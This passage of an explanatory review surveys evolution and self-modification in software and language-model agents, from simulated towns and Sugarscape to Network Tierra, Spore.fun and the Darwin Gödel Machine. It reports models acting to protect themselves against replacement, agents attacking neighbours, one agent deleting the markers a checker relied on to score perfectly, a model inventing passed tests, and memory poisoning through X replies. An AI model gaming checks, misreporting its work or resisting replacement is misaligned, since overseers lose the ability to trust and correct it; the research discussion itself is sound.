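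One role, the conflict mediator Anchor, went further, with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The prompts may explain much of why there was any crime, but not why the Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Claude town none, since all the towns used the same role descriptions.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs and used a newer Grok model for all ten roles. The agent named Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90 percent) in one set of 26 runs and 86 percent in a second set. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported to the police as more of the conflict that its role called for.

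In their version, crimes raised Influence, which raised an agent's pay. They also tested whether this reward mattered by switching these effects off. Crime fell in three of six paired comparisons and rose in the other three. This does not rule out a moderate effect, because runs with identical rules varied widely, from 2 crimes to 123 in one group of five.

The role therefore seems to matter more than the reward, at least for this model. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not run the town without Anchor's instructions or give those instructions to a different agent. They had also adjusted their version of the town to make it as violent as the original Grok town.

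They give another reason to doubt that crime was a survival strategy. They conclude from the original logs that the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy, not violence, and that crime gained the agents nothing of value. But the tool for stealing offered up to ten credits, so an agent might have expected theft to help.

### Attacking, sharing and avoiding poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested survival more directly with a simpler experiment. They used Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents gather food on a grid by following fixed rules, but replaced the rules with language models. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each food source supplied 50. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal,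 but told them in the prompt that they would die if their energy ran out.

When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects "intrinsic reproductive drives". But the prompt listed reproduction among the possible actions and showed each agent its descendants. Offspring had the same model and basic prompt as their parents, so there were no heritable differences for selection to act on.

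The researchers tested behaviour under scarcity by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In some trials they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. The table shows how often agents attacked and how often they carried out the treasure task.

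| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Did the task, safe path | Did the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
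| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per figure. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so even the most striking result in the table is uncertain.

A single survival drive doesn't seem to explain both kinds of behaviour, because models that killed to stay alive should then also have avoided the poison, and only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always entered the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter it, but never attacked and gave energy away in 83 percent of the scarcity trials.

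Refusing to enter the poison is also ambiguous. The prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on it would die soon, so an agent might turn back because it expects to die before collecting the treasure, not because it values its own existence. A clearer test would guarantee that the agent could finish the task before dying.

These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and later models vary just as widely. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models work decisions that affected the models themselves, such as whether to hand over to a replacement. The models acted to protect themselves in 26.4 percent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and depended strongly on the pressures in each scenario.

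### Agents that inherit traits

A population of language-model agents can evolve if the agents reproduce and their offspring inherit traits. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid, gather or steal energy, and die when it runs out or their lifespan ends. An agent can use energy to produce an offspring, which inherits the parent's personality traits with mutations. Agents also leave written notes that others can read and edit after the writer has died.

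The notes gave the population a second form of inheritance. In one run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", then manifestos for freedom in response, and later notes renewing the orders. The agents may have acquired a particular set of notes and loyalties during the run, but the idea of a manifesto came with the model, since political conflicts of this kind are common in human writing.

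*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) takes inheritance further by having a language model write a "genome" that builds and trains its offspring. The genome passed through several generations with heritable mutations. But teaching each offspring from scratch takes a lot of compute and loses much of what the parent knew. Copying the parent's weights avoids this loss, but a lineage that does so can switch off its own mutation and stop evolving. Spore.fun, covered in the next section, moved reproduction out of simulation and onto real markets.

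*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful experiment for separating selection from recall, which involves no violence. Populations of 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem each round for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. New agents, with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so none could plan around the market.

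One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote but did not fine them for mistakes. A third, neutral condition removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen survivors.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% |
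| Random survival | 38% | 67% |

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, apparently because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be chance, but it was about half the rise in the market that fined errors. Without this control, readers would have attributed that market's entire rise to selection.

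When text cost money, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" evolved. Agents with these prompts skipped the written steps they needed to get the right answer. The model could already work through arithmetic, and selection only changed how often the population used that ability.

### Testing for a survival drive

An agent cannot learn from its own death, and the Sugarscape trials involved no selection, so whatever made GPT-4o attack must have come from its training and its prompt. Masumori and Ikegami largely agree, attributing the behaviour to human writing full of reasoning about survival, but they leave open whether it reflects a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

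The dispute is therefore about whether the model has a stable goal or is continuing a familiar story. A stable goal should persist when the story changes, but the evidence is mixed. Telling agents that they were in a game greatly reduced attacks by GPT-4o but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami take the reduction as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a real instinct rather than game-playing. But a model that imitates stories would also change its behaviour if the prompt described a game instead of a disaster.

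*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) tested 12 models and found that longer, more suggestive prompts increased talk of self-preservation in ten of them, while restrictive prompts suppressed it in most. The paper interprets such talk as an echo of how people write about survival. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible" because role-play and instruction-following could explain the results. An agent with real tools can still do harm while playing a role, but the cause of the behaviour affects whether rewording a prompt would be enough to stop it.

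A better control would vary the story and the consequences separately. In one version of the Sugarscape trial, researchers would tell agents in neutral terms that a counter was falling, that they would get no more turns once it reached zero, and that they could take a neighbour's remaining count. In another, they would keep the words "die" and "kill" but explain that everyone returns unharmed on the next turn. If agents have a drive to keep running, they should attack more in the first version, whereas if they are imitating survival stories, they should attack more in the second. The test would be imperfect because a model might still recognise the neutral version as a survival problem.

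Researchers have run only parts of this experiment. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour, but they left the sentence about the agent's own death unchanged. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed a reward but kept the role that called for conflict.

To find out whether an agent acquired a behaviour during a run, researchers need two further comparisons. First, they could put a fresh copy of the model, without the agent's memories or inherited prompt, into the same situation. If a new Claude agent also steals after reading that a neighbour has burned its home twice, then Kade need not have learned anything from its neighbours' norms. Second, in worlds with reproduction, they would need a population in which survival is random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran that control for arithmetic, but there seems to be no published equivalent for killing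 neighbours or avoiding death. The agents described earlier that evolved without any human text also came to attack one another. Such behaviour can therefore arise without stories to copy, but this does not show where it comes from in language models.

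## What happened when evolving programs were connected to real networks and markets?

Two experiments tested the idea that evolution stalls in closed simulations because nothing new comes in. In the 1990s, Thomas Ray ran Network Tierra on up to about 150 real computers, and its programs kept and refined the code that read live data. Spore.fun, which began in December 2024, bred language-model agents that had to pay for their own computing by issuing crypto tokens, and nearly all the agents died out. Neither experiment produced open-ended evolution.

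### Why Ray expected a network to reward intelligence

In the original Tierra, short programs that copied themselves quickly could beat anything more elaborate. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) argued that a network of real computers would change this. Tierra would run in the background on volunteers' machines, using only the processor time their owners weren't using. Some machines would have plenty of spare time and others none, and this would change as people started and stopped work. A program that could find the idle machines would copy itself faster there, which could make up for the extra instructions it needed to find them.

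Ray imagined populations that migrated around the planet every day to stay on the night side. Because people's habits vary, he expected selection to favour programs that checked conditions directly over those that followed a fixed routine. Programs would also have to take account of one another, because if they all moved to the fastest machine, each would get only a small share of its time.

The network didn't have to supply all the complexity. Ray pointed to rainforests that grow with only clean white sand, air, rain and sunlight, yet contain hundreds of thousands of species. Those species have adapted mostly to one another. He hoped that a varied network would start a similar process among programs, and that people could then domesticate the useful ones as farmers domesticated wild plants.

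### An organism with two kinds of cell

The organism Ray's team wrote for the network was more complicated than the original 80-instruction ancestor. It had ten "cells", or points of execution, that ran different parts of the same genome at the same time. Two cells each copied half of the genome, and the other eight gathered data about the network.

Every participating machine sent out a short report on itself, which included its processor speed, its memory size and the number of organisms living there. The sensing cells used these reports as follows:

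1. Each of the eight cells fetches the report of a different machine.
2. It divides the machine's speed by the number of organisms there, which estimates how much processor time each organism gets.
3. The cells compare their results in pairs and keep the better one, which reduces eight machines to four, then two, then one.
4. The organism stores the winner's address and repeats the process with more machines, keeping the stored one in the contest.
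5. When the copying cells finish an offspring, they send it to the stored address.

For example, a machine that runs 9,900 instructions a second and hosts 237 organisms gives each about 42 instructions a second. A machine half as fast with 89 organisms is a better destination because it gives each about 55.

Ray wanted to know whether an organism that already had sensing cells could survive against simpler competitors, and whether evolution would then add more types of cell.

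### What selection did with faulty senses

The team ran tests from November 1996 to February 1997 on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. In these early tests, evolution usually eliminated the sensing cells within 24 hours. In late 1996, mutations first made organisms step through the list of machines one by one instead of comparing them. Then the sensing code disappeared, and organisms chose destinations at random. Organisms without sensing cells tended to add copying cells until they reached the system's limit, which in later tests was 256.

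Sending offspring to random machines was risky because Tierra went to sleep whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse, and an organism sent to a sleeping machine was lost. In December 1996 the team collected 504,589 speed readings, and 37 percent of them were zero. By that measure, more than a third of randomly sent offspring would have been lost.

Random dispersal won anyway because the sensing system had faults. Some reports were unreliable, and in November 1997 the team discovered that a bug made every organism start its search at the top of the list. An organism normally examined only about fifteen machines, so the whole population was choosing among the same fifteen, even on a network of 150. Sensing cells took up instructions and processor time but gave the organism little benefit.

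Populations adapted to other faults too. In an early version, more than 90 percent of organisms that tried to move between machines got lost, and populations quickly evolved to stay where they were. To favour organisms that used the network, the team had the system periodically kill every organism on one machine, so that only lineages with members elsewhere could recolonise it.

Some of the problems affected people outside the experiment. The early organisms requested a new report whenever a stored one was too old. Mutations damaged the code that checked a report's age, which increased this request traffic by a factor of 100 to 1,000 early in a run. In February 1997 someone complained that Tierra was congesting the network, and the team went back to testing within ATR, the Japanese research institute where Ray worked. One cause was a bug that cut some machines off from incoming messages.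 After the next mass killing, no new organisms could reach these machines, so they ran random code, and about one in 64 random instructions sent out a request. The team removed that instruction, but in a larger test that August, Tierra still produced as much as half of the traffic in and out of some sites.

Ray suggested that other bursts of traffic came from mutants that did nothing but jump from machine to machine, never staying long enough for the reaper to remove them. He tested this by writing such a program and releasing 400 copies on four machines. The copies were gone in less than ten minutes, so he concluded that such mutants were unlikely to be the cause.

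### What changed when the senses worked

After fixing the bugs, the team started a new test in November 1997 on 60 machines at ATR. Ray (1998) reports that this time the sensing system stayed intact indefinitely. The organisms kept between 4 and 32 cells of each type and did not fill up with copying cells. They also evolved many different rules for choosing a machine.

Several times, part of the genome was duplicated. The copying cells kept using one copy and the sensing cells the other, and the two gradually diverged. Biologists think that duplication followed by divergence was important in the evolution of complex genomes.

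The number of cell types had not yet increased. Ray later found that sensing had split into two tasks done by separate sets of cells, raising the number of types from two to three. He counted cells as different types if they executed different sets of instructions. Such a difference can be trivial, so someone also had to work out what each set of cells did, which was difficult because evolved machine code is very hard to read.

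These results are fairly good evidence that useful outside data can preserve complexity that selection would otherwise remove. Programs of the same general design lost their sensors when the sensors were faulty and kept them when they worked. The comparison was not controlled, because the team had changed other things between the tests. But the successful test used a smaller network within one institute, so the reliability of the data seems to have mattered more than the network's geographic reach.

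One extra cell type was far less than the explosion of new forms Ray had hoped for. He acknowledged that digital organisms had never held more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He also saw no evidence yet on whether digital evolution could come close to what biological evolution has achieved, or would fall short by a factor of ten billion.

### What never reached the organisms

Network Tierra's organisms could detect only one another and the contents of the machines' reports. The simulator handled all communication, partly for safety, so no organism could read an email or a file on the computer it occupied. If someone was typing a letter, the organisms could detect it only as a speed of zero in that machine's report.

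Other people's work showed up indirectly in the speed readings. In May 1997, eight of 29 machines had spikes in speed about every 65 minutes. The team traced the spikes to another ATR researcher, Erik McDermott, whose calculations ran on the same machines. Tierra ran about twice as fast whenever his calculations paused between rounds. Organisms could in principle have evolved to exploit this rhythm, though there is no sign that they did. The speed readings contained no information about what McDermott was calculating.

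Ray had expected this limit. He thought the network would most likely produce programs that were good at navigating networks, and was much less likely to produce speech or image recognition, because the organisms would not normally encounter the data needed for it.

### How Spore.fun was supposed to work

Spore.fun's agents had far more contact with the outside world. Their language model had been trained on human writing before the experiment began, and they exchanged messages with people on the social network X. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, a company that rents out computing power, launched the project on 25 December 2024. The main study of the project is *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025).

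Each agent issued a meme coin, a crypto token whose price depends almost entirely on its popularity. It also opened an account on X to promote the coin. The rules were:

- **Survival:** An agent pays for its computing from the money its token brings in. It runs in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
- **Reproduction:** An agent may reproduce once its token reaches a valuation of $500,000, counting every unit that could ever exist. For a token with a billion units, that is a price of $0.0005.
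- **Inheritance:** The offspring receives a copy of its parent's settings with random changes, for instance to how often it posts, how its prompts are written, or how much money it keeps available for trading.
- **Death:** An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts itself down, and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

All the agents used the same language model. The only part of an agent that outside events could change directly was its memory.

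Editors who published a translation of Tong's launch article, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), summarised the promise as agents that would evolve "without human intervention" and become more intelligent and diverse with each generation. Phala also advertised evolution without human intervention.

### Thirteen descendants and one survivor

The population grew quickly at first. 0xjs, writing for a Chinese crypto news site, reported that there were already three agents in two generations after six days, with four more on the way. Hu and Rong give the final numbers:

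| Generation | Agents born | Average per agent in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | – |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

From the third generation onwards, agents left fewer than one offspring each on average, so the population shrank. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000.

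All thirteen descendants died before the original agent did. If selection had been improving the agents, some of the later ones should have done better. Their earlier deaths do not prove that they were worse at surviving, because they also faced a worse market. The original launched at the height of a craze, in the same month that a coin linked to an earlier AI agent, Terminal of Truths, reached a valuation of $1 billion. People rushed to buy Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had done much to attract buyers. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code.

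The inherited differences may also have been too small to matter. Hu and Rong describe random changes to the settings as part of the design, but they write that Adam and Eve had identical genetic code. They don't report any inherited setting that made agents more likely to reproduce, so the births and deaths are evidence that agents replicated, but not that they adapted.

### The traders who preyed on launches

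The money for each new token came from wallets that anyone could watch on the blockchain, a public record of transactions. Traders called snipers, many of them automated, monitored these wallets. When an agent launched an offspring's token, the snipers bought up the initial supply within the same block of transactions. That left little for ordinary buyers, and the new agent lost the trading activity it needed to survive.

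Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. They presumably mean the first set of launches, since the original agent was still alive months later.

The developers first responded by spreading the money over seven launches and keeping whichever token the snipers had affected least. Genuine buyers complained, because the agent was about to abandon most of the tokens they could buy. In the next version, the agent launched tokens one after another and watched the early purchases. It dropped any token with suspicious buying and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

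Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race and compare it to Tierra. The resemblance is limited, because Tierra's defences arose through mutation and selection, while programmers wrote Spore.fun's patches against snipers. Without those patches, the agents' lineages might have ended sooner. Hu and Rong acknowledge this problem when they ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving "in the wild".

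### How other people's posts changed the agents

An agent stored every reply and mention it received on X, and these memories influenced what it wrote later. The developers intended this as a source of novelty, but it also let any stranger write to the agent's memory. People found that the agent began repeating an insult if they sent it many times. The text given to the language model before each post now contained many copies of the insult, though the model had not changed.

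Hu and Rong call this memory poisoning and compare it to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated into writing offensive posts within hours of its release in 2016. The wrong speed readings in Network Tierra were a bug that benefited nobody, whereas some of the people supplying data to the Spore.fun agent on X were trying to change what it did. More outside data therefore does not necessarily make an agent better informed, unless it can tell which data to ignore.

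Memory also seems to have made identical agents behave differently. About two weeks after Adam and Eve started, a developer proposed adding "community DNA", settings suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, but Eve supported the proposal. Tong then based two sets of rules on this difference. Adam's descendants would launch tokens without protection from snipers, in the hope of a few huge successes. Eve's would set aside fixed shares of their money for trading and running costs, and would accept people's proposals.

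Hu and Rong describe this disagreement as a form of cultural speciation, but stress that it reflects what was in each agent's memory and not conscious intent. The evidence doesn't establish that memory caused it, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two agents with the same memories can also give opposite answers. To show that memory made the difference, researchers would have to ask many fresh copies of each agent the same question, then swap the memories and ask again. Also, a person, not selection, made the disagreement heritable by writing separate rules for the two families.

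The study has other limits. All 17,214 posts that Hu and Rong collected between January and April 2025 came from the original agent, and 94 percent were replies. Its account of the developers' intentions, and of much of what surprised them, relies on two one-hour interviews with people who had built the project.

### Who paid for the experiment

Spore.fun put other people's money at risk, unlike an evolution experiment on a laptop, because its agents could survive only if people bought their tokens. The tokens produced no income, so one trader's profit had to come from other buyers. Buyers as a group had to lose money, because part of what they paid went to snipers and the agents' computing bills.

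Hu and Rong ask who is responsible for such losses, especially when the agent that issued the token is the grandchild of one a person launched. They also question whether buyers understood the risks. Meme coin traders generally know they are gambling, but they may not have expected the issuer to be a program that strangers could manipulate through its memory.

Consent was also an issue with Network Tierra, on a smaller scale. It ran on machines that belonged to participating institutions, but two users asked the team to remove it from their machines, and it slowed the connections of people who had never agreed to take part.

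If researchers leave agents alone, other people may lose money, but if they step in, the result no longer shows what evolution does by itself. Spore.fun's developers could shut down any agent, so the agents were never fully independent. The agents also depended on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and banned "inauthentic" accounts in April 2025. Agents that nobody could shut down would be a harder problem. Hu and Rong end their ethical discussion by asking whether researchers should run such experiments at all.

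### Does an open environment prevent stasis?

Hu and Rong suggest that digital evolution needs energy or information from outside. They reason from physics that disorder increases in an isolated system, and that life on Earth can become more complex only because it receives energy from the sun.

Tierra more plausibly stopped because a closed world runs out of new problems, whereas markets and networks keep changing independently of the programs connected to them. The analogy to an isolated system does not explain why Tierra stopped, because its computer drew electricity and its organisms received processor time throughout.

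But new problems do not guarantee new kinds of solution. A population might respond to rising and falling prices by switching back and forth between the same two strategies. It might also evolve to ignore changes in its environment, as Network Tierra's organisms did when they sent their offspring to random machines. Evolution can keep producing new things only if environmental changes favour some inherited traits over others for long enough that later improvements can build on earlier ones.

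Spore.fun offered little chance of this. It produced 14 agents in five generations, and traders' mood could completely change a token's price within hours. The inherited settings also mostly adjusted a single design. A mutation could make an agent post more often, but there is no indication that it could add a new ability.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that the run was short and did not demonstrate open-ended evolution. But they also write that the token economy continuously opens up new possibilities, which they say meets one of Tim Taylor's requirements for sustained novelty. A changing market may meet that requirement, but they do not measure whether the agents kept adapting to the changes.

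Network Tierra supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, that varied and reliable outside data can keep a complex organism from losing its complexity. Neither project directly tested the broader version. To test it, researchers could give one population live data and another a looped recording of the same data, and run both until the second stopped producing anything new. They would also need a control population with random reproduction. If openness is what matters, only the population with live data should keep producing new adaptations.

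### Self-funding agents in 2026

Spore.fun has nearly stopped. Its agent has posted nothing on X since January 2026, according to Solana Compass, a site that tracks tokens. In late November 2026, CoinMarketCap listed the token's total value as about $61,600, roughly an eighth of the value a token needed for its agent to reproduce. The price had fallen 99.92 percent from its peak on 1 January 2025, when the billion tokens were worth about $81 million on paper. About 18,500 people or accounts still held the token, but only about seven cents' worth had traded in the previous day.

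Other developers have continued with the idea, including Sigil Wen, whose open-source agent Automaton pays for its own servers and can copy itself. "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," Wen writes in the project's documentation.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen that February, reports that thousands of these agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The summary gives no figures for what they earned, so it is not evidence that they could support themselves.

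Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out two conditions such agents would have to meet. An agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, including those of failed attempts, and new copies must appear faster than people can take them down. As of April 2026, they had found no agents that fully sustained themselves. They considered Spore.fun and similar projects fragile because most relied on a single source of income, usually meme coins. They also warned that an agent adapting to whatever pays best could drift into fraud or spam, even if nobody designed it to.

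The most detailed recent experiment does without both meme coins and language models. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed servers that share freely licensed videos, hold Bitcoin and rent further servers to run copies of themselves. Every twelve hours, a server checks how many days of rent it can afford. With less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest server it knows of and lets its lease expire. It reproduces only if it could still afford

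60 × (1 + c) days

of rent afterwards. Here c is a number called caution, which offspring inherit with small random changes. The first server has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days of rent in reserve.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software with imitation versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market. In one run, the first server received €10,000 and no other money. It multiplied to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, but none were left by day 153. Reproduction could not bring in more money, so each new server used up the same €10,000 faster. At €3.27 a day, that amount rents one server for about 3,060 days, or over eight years, but 33 servers for only about 93 days.

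In the other run, the researchers supplied an income of ten times the rent, but about half of that income was lost in the simulated payment network. They paused the payments when the population reached 60 and resumed them when it fell to 40. The population survived all 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. This shows that the copying mechanism works when money is plentiful, but it does not show that anyone would pay for the service. Storage on these servers costs roughly ten times the commercial rate.

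Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured less cautious servers. After day 200, these servers reproduced about 50 percent faster while income was flowing and died no more often when it paused. But the population's make-up does not clearly support this conclusion. On day 450, the most cautious of three groups made up 43 percent of the servers and the least cautious 40 percent, and average caution was higher in the latest generations than in the first. There was only one run and no comparison in which survival was random, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

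Caution is also the only trait that can evolve in this system. The servers take the rest of their code from a shared online repository, which they check every minute, so whoever controls the repository can rewrite that code across the whole population at once.

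## What do programs change when they can rewrite themselves?

So far, programs that can rewrite themselves have mostly changed their tools and working routines. Agents that rewrite their own code have given themselves better file editors, extra attempts at hard problems and notes on what worked before. Several self-modifying agents have also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, which nobody intended. When comparing these systems, it helps to ask what the program can edit, what evaluates each edit, and who can change the evaluator.

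### Proving that an edit will help

The strictest test for a rewrite is a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a routine that searches for proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formula for the total reward the machine can expect. The search routine looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the search routine too.

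If the program is left alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A successful proof therefore also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms and the initial search method.

The proof requirement also made the machine impractical. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to skip some real improvements. A physical machine must also skip any improvement it lacks the time or memory to prove.

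Requiring proof that a change will help rules out almost every change for an agent built on a language model. To prove that a new search tool would help, the agent would need axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights will respond to the tool on new tasks. The same tool may help one model and make another perform worse.

### Testing edits instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single agent that can run commands and overwrite files. It then repeats these steps:

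1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

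The agents can change their tools, prompts and routines, but the language model underneath stays the same.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score from 0 to 1 and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only a fifth and has no children gets almost the same, 0.047. The rule therefore gives weak agents a chance when the strong ones have already had many children.

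After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks used during the run, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

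| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

Self-modification contributed less than the headline result suggests. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when improved agents did the editing, and by 19 when the original agent made every edit. The archive mattered more, since there was almost no progress without it. These SWE-bench comparisons seem to rest on one run each, and a run took about two weeks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7 percent.

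The archive also limits the damage from bad edits. Only 51 percent of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. The figure was 32.5 percent both in the version without an archive and in the version where the original agent made every edit.

### What the agents changed

The changes would look familiar to a programmer. The original editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. One descendant replaced this with a command that swaps one piece of text for another, and fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later improvements built on that descendant. Other descendants learned to view selected lines, make several attempts at a task, use a language model to pick the best attempt, and take earlier failures into account.

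Some of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. This small gain is better evidence that many of the changes suited one particular model, although Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

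### Raising the score without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one case it invented a report that six software tests had passed, though it had run none.

The agents' code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, a checking program counted an imaginary tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker had nothing to detect, though the model could still invent tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the test, partly by deleting imaginary calls from the text.

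The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents during editing, and report that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough because the checker relied on markers that the agents' own code produced. GenProg's deleted answer files, described earlier, were a similar case. For a checker to be secure, the program must be unable to edit either the checker's code or the evidence it relies on.

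Testing on new tasks would not have fixed this. AIDE², described in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), lets one agent rewrite the code around another and keeps only the changes that pass tests on held-out benchmarks. That should catch an agent that has memorised its practice tasks, but a checker that needs markers to work would still fail on new tasks if those markers were missing.

### Editing the procedure for making edits

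Several successors changed how the system chooses parents or edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do, because a high-scoring agent is not always good at producing better ones. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the editor compares how different agents handled the same task to find which traits made the difference. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), *Group-Evolving Agents* combines material from separate branches of the family tree, much as recombination does.

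Every agent in the original system relied on a fixed, human-written step to decide what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Each "hyperagent" is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both agents.

This matters most outside coding. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at judging research papers probably won't. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting which papers a conference would accept, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, where 1 is perfect for paper review:

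| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagents performed about as well as the system whose editing step people had adapted by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant.

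The meta agents' additions included a program that tracked scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was "too harsh", and its reasoning should be combined with generation 64's better balance.

To test whether the meta agents had become better editors, the researchers froze them and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent typically produced no improvement. Meta agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks raised the score by 0.62, even when they started from the original task agent. Moving only the evolved task agents raised it by 0.10.

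This is good evidence that a program can improve its method of improving programs, but the starting score of zero exaggerates the gain. The original agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank in longer runs with editable meta agents. After 200 rounds, systems that started with evolved hyperagents scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could be chance.

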